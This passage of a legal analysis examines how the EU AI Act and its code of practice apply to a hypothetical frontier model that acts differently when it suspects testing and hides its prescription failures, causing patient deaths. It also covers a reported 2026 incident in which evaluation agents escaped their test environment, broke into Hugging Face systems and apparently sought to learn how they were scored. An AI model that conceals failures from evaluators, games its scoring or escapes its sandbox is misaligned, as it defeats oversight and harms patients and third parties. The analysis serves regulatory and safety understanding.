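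The signatory has probably not broken the code by releasing the model. It evaluated the model with the required methods and released it only after finding the risk acceptable. The AI Office could object that the code also requires safeguards that "ensure" an acceptable risk. But an acceptable risk can still lead to deaths, so the deaths here don't prove that the signatory misjudged the risk when it released the model.

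The Office would have a better argument if the provider had left too small a safety margin for what its tests could miss. If a provider knows that its model nearly always suspects it is being tested, the provider can't give a clean result the same weight as one from a model that suspected nothing. The code requires the provider to document how far its results apply outside the tests, and uncertainty about this should make it more cautious about releasing the model.

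The signatory could still break the code after the deaths. It has ten days to send the AI Office an initial report once it learns that the model was involved. It must also update its Model Report, because its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. If it can't make the risk acceptable again, it has to restrict or withdraw the model.

Critics could make a serious case that the code allows companies to release unverified models. The provider sets its own criteria, chooses most of its tests, writes the report, and can release the model without waiting for a reply from the AI Office. A few companies do much of the research that determines the state of the art, so they don't have to verify alignment if none of them can. After a disaster, the provider could point out that the Commission had assessed the code as adequate. Gardhouse and colleagues have a similar concern about AI agents.

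The critics are right that the provider decides whether to release the model, but this is because the Act doesn't require approval before release. Without the code, the provider could still release the model, and the AI Office would have fewer records to check the provider's decision against. "Licence" is also the wrong word, because the Office can intervene against a signatory that has followed every measure. That power is only useful if the Office uses it, and by early December 2026 the Office had not announced an evaluation of any model.

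### Whether the provider infringed Article 55

The provider has met the duty in Article 55(1)(a) to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art tools. It is less clear whether the provider has met the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, because Article 55(1)(b) does not mention the state of the art.

The AI Office could argue that the provider owes this second duty whatever the state of the art. Patients can't inspect the model or limit what it does, whereas the provider can do both and earns money from it. And if using the best available methods were always enough, a provider would have to do less about hidden misalignment than about a well-understood danger, because nobody knows how to detect the misalignment.

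The provider could answer that the law cannot require the impossible, and that no company could have verified that this model was aligned. If the provider still broke the law, a careful company can't know how to comply, and the Act would punish bad luck. The provider followed a code that the Commission told it to rely on, so adherence should protect it. Otherwise, companies would have little reason to follow the code's most expensive measures.

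EU case law on safety at work gives the provider some support. An EU directive requires employers to "ensure" the safety of their workers, but British law required this only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Commission sued the United Kingdom over the difference and lost in 2007. The Court of Justice did not accept that the directive made employers liable for accidents regardless of fault. Article 55(1)(b) uses the weaker word "mitigate", so it is unlikely to make a provider responsible for every harm its model causes.

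A provider can't claim that complying was impossible, because it could have withheld the model or restricted what customers did with it. EU law interprets impossibility strictly. For example, a member state that fails to recover unlawful state aid can defend itself only by showing that recovery was absolutely impossible, and serious difficulty isn't enough.

The AI Office can't apply this answer without limit either, because a duty to withhold every model whose alignment nobody can verify would ban all frontier models.

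The most sensible reading is between these two positions. Nobody could verify the model, but the provider could have limited the harm it might do. It could have released the model in stages, starting with work where a hidden failure would not injure anyone. It could also have required hospitals to keep a separate program that checked every prescription.

If the provider took such steps in proportion to the danger, it probably complied with Article 55(1)(b), even though patients died. If it let the model run hospital systems unsupervised from the first day because the test results were good, it probably did not comply. Following the code helps the provider here mainly because the provider then has records of which of these precautions it considered and why it rejected some.

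### Withdrawal, fines and damages

The Commission can probably order the provider to withdraw the model even if the provider complied with Article 55. It would first have to confirm through an evaluation that the risk was serious, and the hospitals' records would help. The provider's best argument would be that withdrawal goes too far because a ban on medical use would be enough. This would be convincing if the model concealed failures only in hospitals, but the provider would struggle to prove that.

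Deciding when the model could return would be even harder. The provider would retrain it and present new test results, but the results were also good before the first release. If the model conceals fewer failures in the new tests, it might have become more honest or better at recognising tests. The AI Office should therefore give more weight to safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned, such as the separate program that checks prescriptions.

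A fine is unlikely on these facts. The Commission would have to show that the provider infringed the Act and was at least negligent, which means identifying something a careful company would have done differently. It couldn't point to a missing test, because the provider ran them all. The argument that the law can't demand the impossible is strongest here, since fining a company for missing what nobody could find would not make other companies more careful. A fine would be more likely if the provider had imposed no limits on how hospitals used the model, or had reported the deaths late.

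The argument is much weaker against claims for damages. The injured patients, and the families of those who died, could rely on the new product liability rules, which do not require fault. Making the provider pay shifts the cost of the harm from the patients to the provider without requiring it to do the impossible. A hospital is entitled to expect software that reports its own failures, so a court would probably find the product defective.

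In some countries, the provider could still defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence fits the facts fairly well, because the best tests found nothing. But the claimants would respond that METR and AISI had publicly described the danger months before the release, and courts have sometimes rejected the defence when a danger was known but undetectable in the particular product. The hospitals would have to rely on their contracts or on national negligence law to recover their own financial losses.

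### The same release after a warning

In an otherwise identical case, the outside evaluators tell the provider two weeks before the release that the model behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, and that the results do not support any conclusion about loss of control. The provider releases the model on schedule with the same safeguards.

| Question | Without the warning | After ignoring the warning |
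|---|---|---|
| Did it break the code? | Probably not | Probably |
| Did it infringe Article 55? | Depends on how it limited the harm | Probably |
| Can the Commission order withdrawal? | Probably, after an evaluation | Probably, and perhaps before anyone is hurt |
| Can the Commission fine it? | Unlikely | Likely |
| Can patients claim damages? | Yes, subject to the undiscoverable-defect defence | Yes, and the defence is weaker |

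The provider's main problem under the code is that it judged the risk acceptable based on results that its own evaluators considered unreliable. It could have explained why it disagreed with them, or added safeguards that did not depend on the tests. If it did neither, it had no adequate basis for going ahead.

The same facts would make a fine likely, because the provider could no longer say that any careful company would have made the same mistake. If its managers understood the warning and released the model to meet a launch date, the Commission might even find the infringement intentional.

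Because the warning came from an outside evaluator, the AI Office should have received it by the day of release. The code requires a signatory to include available reports from outside evaluators in its Model Report (Measure 7.4). If the Office did nothing, the provider would probably mention that in its defence, but the Office has no duty to approve the Model Report.

A warning from the provider's own staff might never reach the AI Office. But the code commits signatories to let employees challenge decisions about risk, and not to retaliate against those who inform the authorities (Measure 8.3). An employee could also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. If a warning did reach the Office, it could evaluate the model before any hospital had a problem.

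Still, a warning should not automatically count against a provider. Large AI companies usually have employees who think a release is premature, and some of them will be wrong. If every written doubt became proof of negligence, managers would discourage people from writing doubts down, and providers would choose less critical evaluators. The AI Office should consider what the provider did in response. A company that delayed the release, kept the model away from prescriptions and recorded why it still disagreed with its evaluators might be in a better position than one that never consulted any.

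It also matters whether a warning is general or about a specific model. Every provider has now received a general warning, since METR has published its doubts about Anthropic's methods and UK AISI has stated that "Alignment is not solved". No provider releasing a frontier model in 2027 could credibly claim to be unaware of this, and it is a reason to keep a wider safety margin on every release. If a warning is about one model, the provider has something specific to investigate, and ignoring it is much harder to excuse.

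In a claim for damages, a memo describing how the model conceals failures would almost certainly defeat the provider's argument that nobody could have discovered the defect. A memo that only questioned the tests would weaken that argument less, because the provider might still have had no way to find the defect. But a court could order the provider to disclose either memo, and both would help a hospital suing for negligence.

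### Whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan called it the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. METR found that about 700 agents took part, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

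OpenAI had signed the code, so the incident tests what a signature means when a model does something its developer did not intend. But the harm happened during testing, rather than after the release of a model that had passed every test, which raises the question of whether the Act applied.

The Act exempts testing done before a model is placed on the market. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, this exemption made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the break-in.

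The answer may differ between the two models that OpenAI confirmed were involved. One was Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI was not testing it "prior to" its release, and the exemption would not apply. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but they suggest that it would reject an argument that OpenAI was testing a new version. They generally treat later versions that a provider develops from the same large training run as the same model.

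The Commission would have a weaker case for any model that OpenAI had not yet released, because such a model was probably outside Article 55 in July. Article 55(1)(b) does cover risks from development, and a provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before release if the model crosses the computing threshold by then. The legislature therefore clearly expected some duties to begin early. But these provisions can also apply to a company that later puts the model on the market, and they don't override an explicit exemption for testing.

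The code's commitments cover the period when a developer is testing a model's most dangerous abilities, often with some safeguards switched off, but breaking a commitment is not enough for a fine. This is a strange result for a law concerned with loss of control, because the developer may have the least control over the model during this testing.

### What OpenAI reported and what the EU did

If Article 55 applied, OpenAI had to report any serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. A break-in at a technology company does not clearly fit unless, for example, it caused serious damage or exposed personal data. The code is more specific and gives signatories five days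 to report a serious cybersecurity breach. By signing, OpenAI may therefore have committed to reporting something that the Act did not clearly require.

Incident reports are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell whether the company filed one. 高 quotes a complaint by Benifei, a member of the Parliament, that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The complaint suggests that OpenAI had not filed a report before the post, but members would not normally see such a report.

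By early December, the Commission had only held talks with OpenAI and made formal requests for information, though it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings.

The timing of the break-in would limit any fine. The duties in Article 55 already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet fine providers for breaking them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when an offence was committed, and companies can rely on similar protection against large regulatory fines. OpenAI would therefore have a strong argument that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it finished doing before August. The Commission could still fine it for an infringement that continued after that, such as a risk assessment that it never corrected, or for misleading answers to the requests.

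Hugging Face itself has no claim under the EU's product liability rules. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The EU has no equivalent case yet.

The EU's political response has mostly been international. Uuk reports that Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, cited agents escaping their environments when she promised to keep seeking a global agreement on AI security. Finland and Norway are also leading a plan to set up an international monitor for AI safety, which the EU has backed and 20 more countries have signed. By late September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen the EU's own regulation, and they were concerned about the economic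 and geopolitical costs if other countries did not follow.

The incident could still affect OpenAI's duties without any new law. If OpenAI places an unreleased model from the July tests on the EU market, Article 55 will require the company to assess the risks that the break-in revealed. As a signatory, OpenAI would also have to explain in the Model Report why those risks are now acceptable. The AI Office could compare that explanation with the answers OpenAI gave to its requests in the autumn.
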